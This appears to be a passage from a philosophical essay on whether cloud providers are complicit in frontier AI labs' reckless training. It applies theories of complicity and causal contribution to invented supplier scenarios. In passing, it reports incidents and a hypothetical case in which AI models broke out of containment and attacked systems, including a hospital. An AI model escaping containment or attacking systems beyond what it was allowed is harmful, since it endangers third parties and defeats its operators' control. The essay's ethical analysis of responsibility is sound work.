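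The worry about ordinary business also applies to moral responsibility, though less strongly. One example that troubles American lawyers is a utility that provides telephone service knowing that a customer uses it for illegal bookmaking. A cloud provider also sells a general-purpose service. But a telephone company may have millions of customers, whereas a hyperscaler negotiates its contract with a frontier lab individually, often for tens of billions of dollars. It could ask such a customer how it contains dangerous models without seriously disrupting the cloud business.

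A provider that was merely negligent is harder to call complicit. Kadish would not punish negligent helpers, because he thinks criminal punishment requires at least recklessness. But moral criticism can be milder than criminal punishment, and Lepora and Goodin's minimum for complicity covers a provider that should have found out about the lab's recklessness.

The provider could also be the one that knows about the danger, while the lab is only negligent. Suppose the hyperscaler's engineers notice suspicious traffic leaving the cluster, while the lab has carelessly stopped checking. If the hyperscaler says nothing and keeps the machines on, it knowingly helps the lab do something dangerous, and it might deserve more blame than the lab. It would be strange to say that the hyperscaler can't be complicit because the lab was only negligent.

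The case for allowing complicity in unintended wrongs therefore seems stronger, at least for moral responsibility. Bazargan-Forward is more cautious and says one version of the question needs further work: whether an agreement to act for someone can make that person answerable for wrongs they foresaw but didn't intend.

### Misuse and diffuse social harm

If a lab trained a model to break into its competitors' systems, the principal and the wrong would both be easy to identify. The remaining questions would be how much the provider contributed and what it knew. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, by contrast, their models attacked systems that the companies hadn't meant them to attack.

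Misuse by customers is more complicated. If a criminal uses a lab's model to empty bank accounts, the criminal is the principal, the lab is at most a secondary agent, and the cloud provider that rented machines to the lab is another step removed. Kadish observes that each additional person whose action is needed makes the harm less likely, until the risk is no longer substantial enough for recklessness. But if the lab released the model without reasonable safeguards, the lab itself would have committed a wrong, and the provider could be complicit in that. A provider is also closer to any misuse when it sells the model through its own cloud, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude, because it then deals with the customer directly.

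Diffuse social harm may involve no wrong. Suppose thousands of employers each decide, lawfully and after fair notice, to use AI instead of hiring school-leavers, and young people in some towns can no longer find work. This harms them, and perhaps their government ought to help, but it may be that no employer has wronged them. If neither the employers nor the lab has acted wrongly, nobody can be complicit in what happened.

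Christopher Kutz's account is more promising for harms of this kind. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, quotes Kutz as holding people accountable for "the harm or wrong we do together". His account therefore doesn't always require an individual wrongdoer, but it does require people who intentionally participate in something together, and employers who make separate hiring decisions don't seem to do that. Levine's own example is a person who buys stock in a company whose negligence kills people, which involves a defined organisation that did something wrong.

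A harm can also look diffuse when several parties have each done something slightly wrong. Reed and colleagues describe how AI supply chains fragment accountability. For example, a developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the user knows the intended use but not the weaknesses. They suggest allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This could help when several companies carelessly caused a harm, but it doesn't make the loss of jobs in the example a wrong.

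### If frontier development is permissible

Many people think developing frontier AI is permissible or even good. OpenAI describes its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It also expects that other developers' models will soon be as capable as its own, and that defenders will therefore have to prepare for attackers who use AI. Supporters can add that society accepts other technologies, such as cars and aeroplanes, that endanger some people who never agreed to the risk.

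Critics can answer that a company has no right to risk people's lives for a benefit that may go mostly to others, especially if the worst outcomes are much worse than a plane crash. Much of the disagreement about cloud providers is about whether labs are justified in taking such risks.

If frontier development is permissible in general, a provider isn't complicit merely because it makes such development possible. It may deserve some credit for the benefits, and withholding compute could stop useful research, including research on safety. But a permissible activity can still be carried out recklessly. A company that sells surgical instruments isn't complicit in anything when surgeons operate normally, but it might be if it kept supplying a surgeon it knew operated drunk.

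The opposite view is that frontier development is wrong in itself because the risk is too great. If so, even the most careful lab is a principal wrongdoer, and every lease of compute for frontier training contributes to a wrong. A provider couldn't defend itself by showing that it chose its customers well.

On a middle position, training is permissible only with adequate safeguards. OpenAI seems to accept something like this. After the Hugging Face incident, it temporarily paused some training, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards. On this position, a provider could start or stop contributing to a wrong during a single contract.

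### How a provider can wrong people directly

A provider can also do wrong when the lab does not. Suppose the hyperscaler has promised to keep the cluster isolated from the internet. Its staff discover that the isolation is faulty but don't tell the lab, because repairs would take the cluster offline for a week. The lab reasonably relies on the promise, and the model reaches the hospital. The hyperscaler has itself recklessly endangered the patients, but it isn't complicit, because the lab did nothing wrong.

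Irregular's role in the Anthropic incidents was somewhat similar, but neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic says both could have done more to find it. If both were careless, each is responsible for its own carelessness, whether or not it was complicit in the other's.

Bazargan-Forward thinks direct responsibility covers most ordinary cases of complicity too. He compares two ways of trying to kill an enemy. In one, I ask a friend to do it and think there is a 60% chance he will. In the other, I build a killing machine that works 60% of the time. He argues that if the enemy dies, I am liable on the same basis in both cases, because I culpably acted in a way that caused the death. On this account, someone who supplies a gun for a robbery is liable because of the risk they created, so derivative liability adds nothing.

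Kadish distinguishes participating in another person's crime from recklessly risking it. He imagines a sick employee who gives a known burglar the combination to his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. The burglar later uses the combination to steal. Kadish writes of someone who recklessly risks a burglary in this way, "His fault is risking burglary by another, not participating in a burglary." An accuser who can't show that a hyperscaler was complicit in a lab's wrong might still show that the hyperscaler took an unreasonable risk with other people's safety.

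This charge also has limits. A supplier may normally count on a competent customer to take care, so a hyperscaler with no reason to doubt a lab isn't reckless for renting it a cluster. Some complicit acts also create no unreasonable risk. The hyperscaler's two-day delay in shutting down the cluster may be an example. If the delay made everyone safer overall, it put nobody at unreasonable risk, but the hyperscaler was still complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account.

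## Does indispensable computing power make a provider's contribution greater?

A lab needs a very large amount of computing power to train a frontier model, but it could manage without much else that it buys, such as office furniture. One might conclude that a cloud provider contributes more to a lab's recklessness than an ordinary supplier does.

Every training run needs compute, but it doesn't follow that any one provider is indispensable, just as a bakery that needs flour may be able to do without any particular mill. A provider would be indispensable only if it controlled all the suitable machines, and labs such as Anthropic rent from several companies.

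### Three suppliers, then four

Suppose a lab needs 100 units of compute for a training run. It rents 45 from Alder, 40 from Birch and 30 from Cedar, all invented companies. The lab trains recklessly, and its suppliers know this.

The lab has 115 units in total. It would have 70 without Alder, 75 without Birch, and 85 without Cedar, so it needs all three providers. But it doesn't need every unit, since the run would still have gone ahead if Alder had held back 15 of its 45.

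If a fourth supplier, Dogwood, rents the lab another 35 units, the lab has 150 in total. It can still complete the run if any one supplier withdraws, since even without Alder it has 105 units. It can't complete the run with only two suppliers, because even the largest pair, Alder and Birch, supply only 85. There are therefore four smallest sets of suppliers that are enough for the run. Each set contains three companies, and each company belongs to three of the four sets.

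After Dogwood's arrival, none of the four companies is necessary, because the run would have happened even if any one of them had not taken part. If only necessary contributions counted, none of the companies would be complicit, even though the lab would have had no machines without the four of them.

The lab might spread the run across all 150 units, or it might leave Dogwood's machines idle in case another cluster fails. Some theories treat these cases differently.

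### Does a contributor have to make a difference?

Gardner argues that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. He starts from a remark by the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who was willing to let a lie come into the world, "but not through me". Solzhenitsyn seems to imply that a wrong can come through people who make no difference to it. Gardner doesn't see how it could, since people who are implicated must have affected what the wrongdoer did.

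The hard cases for Gardner involve help that the wrongdoer didn't need, such as when someone lends tools to a burglar who uses them but could have got in anyway. Gardner follows English law in holding that the lender is complicit only if the tools assist the burglar. If they do, Gardner thinks the lender has made a difference by replacing a burglary in which he would have had no part with one he contributed to. The lender can't treat the two as cancelling out, because he stands in a different relation to the burglary he helped with.

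On this view, all four suppliers contribute if the lab spreads the run across all their machines. If Dogwood's machines stay idle and have no effect on the lab, Dogwood has tried to assist and failed. The attempt may be wrong, but Gardner wouldn't call it complicity.

In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2008) distinguishes causing something from making a causal contribution to it. He thinks a contribution need not be necessary to the result, and that someone who contributes to one event also contributes to whatever that event contributes to. On this view, if Alder contributes to the training and the training contributes to a break-in, Alder contributes to the break-in, even though the lab freely chose to train.

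In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) replies that the difference Gardner has found is not causal. If an accomplice gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, the murder is committed in a red shirt, but the shirt has no bearing on the killing. Kutz tests whether help had an effect by removing it from the wrongdoer's resources, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the wrong still happens. Without Alder's 45 units, the run still happens. By this test, neither Alder nor any of the other three had an effect on whether the lab trained recklessly.

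Kutz nevertheless thinks unneeded help can make someone complicit. One of his examples is an 1894 American case about a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law were out to kill Ross. Tally told a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning Ross, and the brothers-in-law killed Ross. It was unclear whether the warning would have saved him, but the court thought it enough if Tally had deprived him of "a single chance of life". Kutz accepts that Tally was complicit but denies that this means he was a cause of the death. Similarly, a spare rifle helps cause a killing only if the other guns jam.

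In a particular case, Kutz requires only that the help *could* have made a difference. Causation matters earlier, when we decide which kinds of help are dangerous enough to hold people liable for. He applies this view to American government lawyers who wrote memos defending abusive interrogations after September 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the lawyers' approval, but Kutz thinks the lawyers are as complicit as anyone who gives unneeded help to a well-supplied wrongdoer.

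On Kutz's view, Dogwood's contribution could be enough for complicity even if its machines never ran. He adds that the accomplice's state of mind unites cases of complicity, and that it must concern both the accomplice's own act and the principal's. A supplier without that state of mind would not be an accomplice, however many machines it supplied.

Björn Petersson defends the causal condition against Kutz. He writes about members of groups who share responsibility for what the group does, but much of his reasoning also applies to suppliers. He points out that Kutz assumes an act can cause an outcome only if the outcome depended on it. Some philosophers reject this assumption. If they are right, Alder may have helped to cause the run even though the run would have gone ahead without Alder.

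Petersson thinks the assumption, if right, needs refining, because a cause can affect *when* or *how* something happens without affecting *whether* it happens. Without Alder, the lab would have had 105 units instead of 150, so the run would presumably have taken longer, and the other clusters would have done Alder's share of the work. So Alder can't show that it was uninvolved just by pointing out that the run would have happened anyway.

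This refinement may seem to count too many things as causes. Petersson considers the bombing of Dresden in 1945 and imagines a mother whose letter was in one pilot's back pocket. Without her, the raid would have differed in a tiny detail. He answers that affecting an outcome in some way is necessary for being a cause of it but not sufficient, so we don't have to count the mother. This answer is fair, but he doesn't offer a full theory of what else a cause needs. For compute, the missing part seems easier to supply. Unlike the red shirt, which did none of the killing, Alder's machines did some of the calculations that produced the model.

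Petersson also discusses harms that people cause without acting together. The cod stock off Newfoundland would have collapsed even if one trawler had stayed in port, and the crews probably didn't see themselves as part of a common project. To work out who might be responsible, we have to start from the collapse and ask who was causally involved in it. Suppliers that sign separate leases are in a similar position. Alder and Birch may never have spoken to each other, but both are candidates for complicity because the lab trained on their machines. Without the causal condition, it would be harder to explain why they are candidates and the lab's caterer isn't.

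For machines the lab uses, Petersson's wider condition therefore seems better than a test that counts only necessary contributions. Gardner and Kutz disagree more sharply about idle machines, but this may seldom matter for cloud leases. A lab knows when it has rented spare capacity, and may take bigger risks because one broken cluster won't stop the run. Dogwood would then have influenced the lab without doing any calculations, and Gardner could count this as a causal contribution.

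Kutz needs a more unusual case to show that help can count without having any effect. Larkin, a New Zealander, overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling them. He arrived after the burglary was over, so the court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact, but Kutz thinks he would have been an accomplice if he had come in time. Unlike these men, a lab would probably know who its suppliers are.

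### Essential and potentially essential contributions

Lepora and Goodin accept merely potential contributions, and they also ask how central a contribution was. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that centrality covers both how much someone contributes and how essential the contribution is.

*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) sets out their two categories. A contribution is *essential* if it is necessary for the wrong "in every suitably nearby possible world", meaning every course of events similar enough to the actual one. It is *potentially essential* if it is necessary on "some (but not all) possible paths" by which the wrong might occur. A back-up assassin who never has to fire makes a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin might have missed.

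All four suppliers make potentially essential contributions. If Birch's data centre had lost power, the lab would have needed Alder, Cedar and Dogwood. Dogwood's contribution is potentially essential even if its machines stayed idle, so on this point Lepora and Goodin are closer to Kutz than to Gardner. Katz says such contributions provide "a sort of modal security", because they protect the outcome against things that might have gone wrong.

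With three suppliers, each contribution was necessary as things stood, but may not have been essential. Suppose Dogwood had 35 units free and could have connected them within a day. If Alder had pulled out, the lab would have called Dogwood and carried on with 105 units. There would then be a nearby course of events in which the run went ahead without Alder, so Alder's contribution would be only potentially essential. A ready replacement can therefore change a contribution from essential to potentially essential, but the excuse that "someone else would have supplied it" can't show that there was no contribution.

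Whether a contribution is essential can also change with time. In the hospital case, the model broke into the hospital a week after the managers refused to pause. If the hyperscaler had switched off the cluster on the day of that refusal, the lab would have struggled to find many thousands of connected chips elsewhere within the week, so the hyperscaler's contribution during that week was probably essential. Signing the lease may have been only potentially essential, because the lab might have had time to find a rival provider if the hyperscaler had declined.

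Real contracts have a similar pattern. Anthropic buys capacity well in advance and can't switch providers quickly, so a provider could be essential to a training run this month even if Anthropic could replace it within two years. Someone who calls a provider essential should say what it is essential to and over what period.

It is uncomfortable to give much moral weight to whether a contribution is essential. When Dogwood joins, Alder's contribution stops being essential, although Alder does the same thing as before. If essential contributions were much worse, a lab could improve the moral position of all its suppliers by ordering more compute than it needed. Katz raises a similar worry about shoppers. If a purchase makes the buyer complicit only when it makes a difference, a woman who wants a dress made by child slaves could avoid complicity by buying it from a huge retailer, which wouldn't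 notice one sale, instead of from a man with a market cart.

A merger can have the opposite effect. Suppose Cedar and Dogwood merge into one company with 65 units. Without that company the lab has only 85 units, so the merged company is necessary although neither Cedar nor Dogwood was. The lab uses the same machines as before, but one company can now stop the run with a single decision. Whether a supplier is essential therefore seems to depend on what one decision could have prevented, and not just on how much help the supplier gave.

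A cloud provider usually makes a larger contribution than any one of Katz's shoppers. In one of his examples, a retailer would change its behaviour only if fewer than ten thousand people bought the dresses, but a million do. Katz argues that each buyer still contributes causally, but admits that the contribution is likely to be very small. By contrast, each of the four suppliers provides at least a fifth of the lab's machines.

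### Degrees of causation

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) proposes a way to measure how great a contribution is, based on the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act passes the test if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without that act.

In one example, a jogger is trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Three people lift it off, although any two would have been enough. None of the three was necessary, and none could have lifted the trunk alone. But each was necessary to a pair that could have lifted it, so each contributed to the rescue.

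The same test works for the suppliers. Alder is a necessary element of the set of Alder, Birch and Cedar. Katz discusses a case with the same structure, in which four voters all support a measure that needs three votes. Each vote passes the test because it is necessary to a set of three. Katz instead says that each vote was a necessary part of the full set of four, because a different set would have been sufficient without it. This isn't quite right, since the other three votes would still have passed the measure.

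The test's result for idle machines depends on what we count as the contribution. If we count making 35 units available, Dogwood belongs to a sufficient set even if its machines never ran, but if we count only calculations, it belongs to one only if they ran. Gardner insists that help must actually assist, which is a reason to count only calculations, at least where the idle machines had no effect on what the lab did.

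A single application of the NESS test shows only whether a contribution is a cause, so the contribution's size makes no difference within one sufficient set. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee in which a proposal needs 51 votes and only two members support it, one with 35 votes and the other with 20. The first member isn't more of a cause than the second, because the proposal would have failed if either had withheld support.

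However, one act can be necessary to more sufficient sets than another, and Braham and van Hees use this to define degrees of contribution. They count the sufficient sets to which each agent's act is necessary, then divide that count by the total for all agents, so that the shares add up to one. With three suppliers, there is only one sufficient set, and each supplier gets a third. With four, each supplier is necessary to three sets, the total is twelve, and each gets a quarter. Alder supplies 50% more than Cedar but gets the same share.

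Applying their method to some variations gives these results:

| Arrangement | Causal shares |
|---|---|
| Three suppliers with 45, 40 and 30 units | 1/3 each |
| Four suppliers with 45, 40, 30 and 35 units | 1/4 each |
| The same four, but Alder has 60 units | Alder and Birch 1/3 each, Cedar and Dogwood 1/6 each |
| Cedar and Dogwood merged, counted as one supplier | Merged company 3/5, Alder and Birch 1/5 each |
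| Cedar and Dogwood merged, their leases counted separately | Merged company 1/2, Alder and Birch 1/4 each |
| Four suppliers, plus the lab's decision to train | Lab 5/17, each supplier 3/17 |

A provider's size affects the shares only when it changes which combinations of providers can support the run. If Alder has 60 units, Alder and Birch can together support the run without any other provider, so both their shares rise, even though Birch has done nothing new.

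Braham and van Hees considered counting only the sufficient sets that contain no unnecessary members. In the basic example with four suppliers, this makes no difference. But they also describe a committee that passes a proposal if one powerful member votes for it, or if any three of the other four do. If all five vote in favour, counting only these sets gives the powerful member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, which seems backwards. Counting every sufficient set in which a member's vote is necessary gives the powerful member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. In the same way, a company whose cluster could run the whole job by itself shouldn't get a smaller share than each of four companies whose clusters couldn't.

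The two rows about the merger follow from another choice, whether to count firms or their separate acts. Braham and van Hees discuss three firms that each dump enough toxin into a river to kill all the fish, so each has a third of the causal contribution. One firm then takes over another's business, including its dumping. If we count firms, the two remaining firms get half each. Because the pollution hasn't changed, Braham and van Hees prefer to count each act of dumping separately, which gives the larger firm two thirds. By the same reasoning, the merged cloud company should get a half, the sum of the old shares. That seems right as a measure of the company's contribution, but it leaves out its new ability to stop the run by itself.

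This count also doesn't measure how indispensable a supplier is, because it can give a necessary supplier a smaller share than an unnecessary one. If ten suppliers each provide ten of the 100 units, all ten are necessary, but each gets a share of only a tenth, which is less than the quarter that Dogwood gets without being necessary.

The result also depends on whose acts we include. Braham and van Hees assume we already know which events are relevant, but this is easier to know in a vote than in a supply chain. Adding the lab's decision to train lowers every supplier's share, and adding the electricity company would lower it again. With three suppliers and the lab, each gets a quarter, so Cedar contributes the same amount as the lab that chose to train recklessly.

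Few people would accept that as a verdict on who did what. Gardner's view that contributions differ in kind as well as in amount would explain why, since the lab contributes directly and Cedar contributes through the lab. Gardner is replying to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds that causal contributions differ only in degree. If Gardner is right, a single scale leaves out the important fact that the lab's contribution is direct. Either way, Braham and van Hees would not treat the shares as shares of responsibility, since they allow that someone with a partial causal share might be fully responsible.

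### Can causes have degrees?

Some philosophers doubt that causal contribution comes in degrees. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that it does, pointing out that much of our everyday thought relies on the idea, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, agree that such questions are reasonable, but argue that something other than causation comes in degrees.

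Baron and colleagues discuss a case in which people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid pollutes the lake, while all but a drop of another's evaporates. The first person seems more culpable. Baron and colleagues argue that we can explain this by saying he caused more pollution, rather than that he was more of a cause of it, so the case doesn't require causation itself to come in degrees.

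Similarly, if the lab divides the work in proportion to the machines, Alder does 30% of the calculations and Cedar does 20%. We can say this without deciding whether Alder was more of a cause of the run. It is less clear how these shares bear on each supplier's part in the wrong. The lab's decision to train without containment can't be divided into calculations the way pollution can be divided into litres, so doing 30% of the work doesn't amount to committing 30% of the recklessness.

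Baron and colleagues also object that rival measures of causation give very different results. Suppose lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire. If we measure how *necessary* each was, oxygen contributed more than lightning, because no fire could have started without oxygen, but a careless smoker might have started one without lightning. If we measure how close each came to being *sufficient*, lightning contributed more, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

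In some ways, compute is like the oxygen in a forest fire started by lightning. It scores highly on necessity, because the reckless training could not have happened without it, but much lower on sufficiency, because a cluster can run for months without anyone doing anything reckless. The managers' refusal to pause is more like the lightning, given that the cluster was already running. Someone who argues that providers contribute more because compute is indispensable is measuring contribution by necessity and needs a reason to prefer that measure.

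One other measure ranks causes by how close they are in time to the effect. Another uses the amount of energy, or some other conserved physical quantity, that passes from cause to effect. On a measure of that type, Alder's larger cluster would presumably count for more than Cedar's, whereas Braham and van Hees give them equal shares. Baron and colleagues think it is unclear how we could rationally choose between such theories.

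Surveys don't settle whether causation comes in degrees. When psychologists ask people how far they agree that one thing caused another, many choose an answer in the middle of the scale. These people may think of causation as a matter of degree, or they may doubt whether the thing was a cause at all. Baron and colleagues cite research by O'Neill and others which found that people who gave middling answers also tended to be less confident.

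Baron and colleagues also reject a compromise from Alex Kaiserman, who holds that causation itself has no degrees but contributions to it do. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman would treat the joint causes of an event the same way. Baron and colleagues think we can always appeal directly to whatever else comes in degrees instead.

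Their objection is less serious for Lepora and Goodin than for Braham and van Hees. Lepora and Goodin need some contributions to be more central than others, but they don't need to assign each one a degree of causation. We can ask separately how much of the work a provider's machines did and how easily the lab could have managed without them. If the hyperscaler in the hospital case supplied the lab's only cluster, it did all the calculations and probably nobody could have replaced it within the week, so its contribution was large in both respects. Cedar was one of four suppliers and did a fifth of the calculations, and the lab could have continued without it.

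## Do cloud providers share the labs' purpose?

In the four-supplier example, Cedar did a fifth of the calculations for a reckless training run. We can say that without knowing whether Cedar hoped the lab would beat its competitors or cared only about the rent. For philosophers who explain complicity by participation, this difference in motive matters more than the number of machines.

### Participatory intention

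The chapter *Acting Together* in Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), his main account of the subject, opens with two partners who plan to rob a bank. One recruits a driver who knows he is taking part in a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked his customer's police record but didn't. A guard dies in the robbery. Kutz asks which of these people we mean when we say "they" robbed the bank.

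His answer depends on what he calls a *participatory intention*, which Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, quotes him as defining as an intention to do one's part in a collective act. One's part is the task one ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. Participants needn't picture the goal in the same way, as long as their pictures overlap enough that some outcome would satisfy all of them.

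By this definition, the driver participates, because he drives to help a robbery succeed, and a bank robbery counts as one. The gun dealer doesn't seem to participate, because he is only selling a gun and presumably doesn't intend to help with a robbery, though we can blame him for being careless.

Kutz builds his *Complicity Principle* on this kind of intention. Under the principle, a person is accountable because they intentionally participate in a wrong that others do or a harm that others cause (the *basis* of accountability). They are accountable for the wrong or harm that the participants do together, whatever difference their own part made (the *object* of accountability). For example, the firebombing of Dresden involved so many aircrew that no individual member made a difference, but on Kutz's view each one is accountable for the whole raid.

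Kutz's account of authorship explains how this is possible. If I buy the cheese for a picnic and you buy the wine, I am the *exclusive author* of buying the cheese, but we are both *inclusive authors* of the picnic. I am connected to the picnic because I bought the cheese for its sake. If Cedar were an inclusive author of the reckless run, it would have to answer for the run, not just its 30 units.

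### Bratman's stricter account

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, sets stricter conditions for a shared intention. As Lawson describes his view, each person must know that the other has a similar enough intention, and must hold their own partly because they know this. Their intentions must also interlock, meaning that each person intends the other's to be effective. The two also respond to each other as they act. Two friends on a walk, for example, match their pace and take turns fighting off the brambles, unlike strangers who happen to walk the same path at the same speed.

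Kutz agrees that walking together works like this, but he doesn't want to demand as much of every collective act. If we did, too many people could escape blame by saying they were just doing their jobs, and so could members of a crime syndicate whose bosses deliberately tell each of them very little. Bratman doesn't offer his account as a theory of who is to blame.

Kutz's standard is much easier to meet than Bratman's, which makes it useful to apply both. A provider that doesn't meet Kutz's standard doesn't share the lab's purpose in any sense that matters to a participation account, and one that meets Bratman's shares it in a strong sense.

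### The three types of supplier

The hyperscaler in the hospital case, an arm's-length lessor, could say, "We only rent out machines." Kutz rejects some disclaimers of this sort. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes Kutz's example of Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university lab on a technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only if we see her as working towards the Department's goal.

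By the same test, the hyperscaler probably has no participatory intention towards the training, which makes it more like the gun dealer than the driver. We can explain everything it does for the lab as renting out machines, without appealing to the lab's goal. It would do much the same for a weather service.

In a large lease, the cloud provider and the lab agree on a delivery date and plan around each other. They cooperate only to carry out the lease, much as a landlord and tenant can cooperate over keys and repairs without the landlord taking part in what the tenant does in the building.

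Technical partners are different because their work is part of training the models. When Amazon's engineers design a chip around the needs of Anthropic's models, we can't explain their choices without mentioning that training. They are doing their part in it, which is enough for Kutz. The work may well meet Bratman's standard too, since each company needs the other's plan to succeed. Anthropic's engineers can plan software for a chip that Amazon hasn't built yet, while Amazon changes the chip to suit the software they are planning.

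Cloud providers that also invest in labs are harder to classify. An investor wants the lab to prosper, but it can want this without intending to do its part in bringing it about. If Google bought shares in a lab so that the lab could train a larger model, Google would be contributing with the lab's goal in mind. If it bought them because it expected the price to rise, it might have no goal beyond a profitable sale. An investor that leaves all the planning to the lab doesn't share an intention with it in Bratman's sense, however large its stake.

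### What shares, chips and press releases show

Owning equity in a lab or taking a share of its revenue gives a provider a motive to help it, but the same motive can lead to very different intentions. Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it probably wants to profit whichever one wins, since it can hardly intend each to beat the other.

Supplying a lab is even weaker evidence of a common goal. Anthropic's compute suppliers include SpaceXAI, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). SpaceXAI also makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude, so it presumably wants Anthropic to pay for compute and Grok to take Anthropic's customers.

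Joint chip design is much better evidence of a shared purpose, because engineers have to know what a chip is for before they can adapt it to that use. But it shows only a shared interest in faster or cheaper training. The same chip would suit a careful or a reckless training run equally well, so we can't infer from its design which kind the partner had in mind.

Companies also announce their aims. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, the two companies said their partnership would support OpenAI's effort to create artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that safety would stay at the centre of the work. Press releases are advertising, and a company that has just invested a billion dollars in another will naturally praise its mission. But a critic who quotes the part about artificial general intelligence can't ignore the part about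 safety. To show that Microsoft meant only the first, the critic would need other evidence, such as private messages in which Microsoft pressed for less testing.

Anthropic's stated purpose causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to balance its investors' profits with developing AI for the benefit of humanity (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). A cloud provider that adopts this purpose hasn't adopted a wrongful one.

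Anthropic's business plan may be less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow development unless the whole industry does. This is one commentator's summary of a long legal document, but if he is right, a provider that shares Anthropic's plan shares the aim of reaching recursive self-improvement before others do, and haste can make a lab reckless. The provider still wouldn't share an aim of being reckless, since a lab can hurry and yet stop when its safeguards fail.

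### Sharing the aim without sharing the recklessness

The managers in the hospital case wanted to release their model before a competitor released one. They didn't want any risk that it would break into a hospital, and they would surely have used working containment if it had been free and caused no delay. Their decision was wrong because they were willing to endanger other people, not because of their goal.

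In Kutz's example of a company that makes land mines, as Lawson recounts it, the vice-president in charge of sales has to encourage customers to buy the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive or reliable they are. The mines are meant to cause harm, so nobody can fully share the company's purpose without sharing a harmful one. By contrast, the hospital lab's managers may not have had a wrongful purpose, so a provider could share all of their purposes without sharing a wrongful one.

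Proving that a provider wanted powerful models therefore shows less than it might seem. But a provider can't clear itself by saying it never wanted anyone to get hurt, because the lab's managers could say the same.

If accomplices had to share a wrongful purpose, Kadish's pistol coach could not be complicit in her student's recklessness. A better test is whether the provider intentionally took part in the reckless act and understood what made it dangerous.

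Pauer-Studer seems to disagree, since she says in a note that recklessness and negligence do not seem sufficient for complicity. But she is discussing the accomplice's state of mind. A provider that knows the containment is broken and deliberately helps the training continue isn't merely careless, even though the wrong it helps with is recklessness.

She also cites an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that shows why understanding matters. A man who saws a plank without knowing that it is oak intentionally saws a plank, but he doesn't intentionally saw an oak plank. Similarly, if a technical partner helps with the hospital lab's run without having heard about the engineers' report, it intentionally helps to train a model, but it doesn't intentionally help to train one *without containment*. If it reads the report and carries on, it loses this excuse.

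Kutz's overlap condition gives an odd result when the partner hasn't heard that containment is missing. Suppose the partner means to help train a properly contained model, while the managers will accept the model with or without containment. A contained model would satisfy both, so their goals overlap and they count as acting together, even though the partner never meant to support the actual run. It would be harsh to hold the partner accountable for the missing containment just because the two goals could have been satisfied together.

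In *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, Atenasio (2018) gives the example of four people who rob a bank, one of whom shoots a guard. Atenasio holds all four responsible for the murder, assuming that it was part of the plan and that they all knew this. The example suggests that it is better to ask whether training without containment was part of the plan that the partner joined.

The answer changes if frontier development is wrong in itself, as some critics believe. The partner would then intend the wrongful act itself, and it wouldn't matter whether it knew about the containment. A technical partner's position would be much worse than a lessor's, because designing machines for frontier training would mean taking part in the wrong.

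### Is participatory intention too broad?

Atenasio argues that Kutz makes too many people responsible for too much. He imagines a baker who provides bread for the bomber crews and sees this as helping to destroy Dresden. On Kutz's account, the baker seems to have a participatory intention. If so, the baker is responsible for mass murder, despite having no authority over the crews and perhaps never having met them.

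Kutz justifies this connection by arguing that when participants' intentions overlap, each person's actions express the will of the others. Atenasio finds this too vague. If thirty people all believe that it is raining in Seattle, their beliefs have the same content, but one person's belief doesn't express another's. He thinks Kutz needs to explain why intentions with the same content should be different.

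The baker case may be less of a problem for Kutz than it seems. In *Complicitous Accountability*, another chapter of the book, Kutz treats participatory intention as a "threshold condition". Someone who meets it is accountable for the wrong "in some form", but how others should respond depends on where that person stands in relation to the wrong and its victims. Kutz also distinguishes people with *executive* intentions, who direct the whole project, from people with *subsidiary* intentions, who only mean to do their own jobs within it. So Kutz can hold the baker accountable without calling him a mass murderer. This reply works only if the baker is accountable for less than the crews are, but under the Complicity Principle they are all accountable for what they did together.

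Participatory intention can also be too narrow a test for cloud providers. Suppose two hyperscalers rent identical clusters to a lab that both know trains recklessly. The head of the first believes in the lab's mission and sees the lease as a way to serve it, while the head of the second doesn't care what the lab does. On Kutz's account, the first company may be a participant and the second not. But both did the same thing with the same knowledge, and the second company's indifference to a known danger does little to excuse it.

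Kutz recognises that participation doesn't cover every case. A later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, discusses facilitation and what he calls unstructured harms, such as pollution by many people who don't intend to pollute together. He says pollution lacks the usual basis for applying the Complicity Principle.

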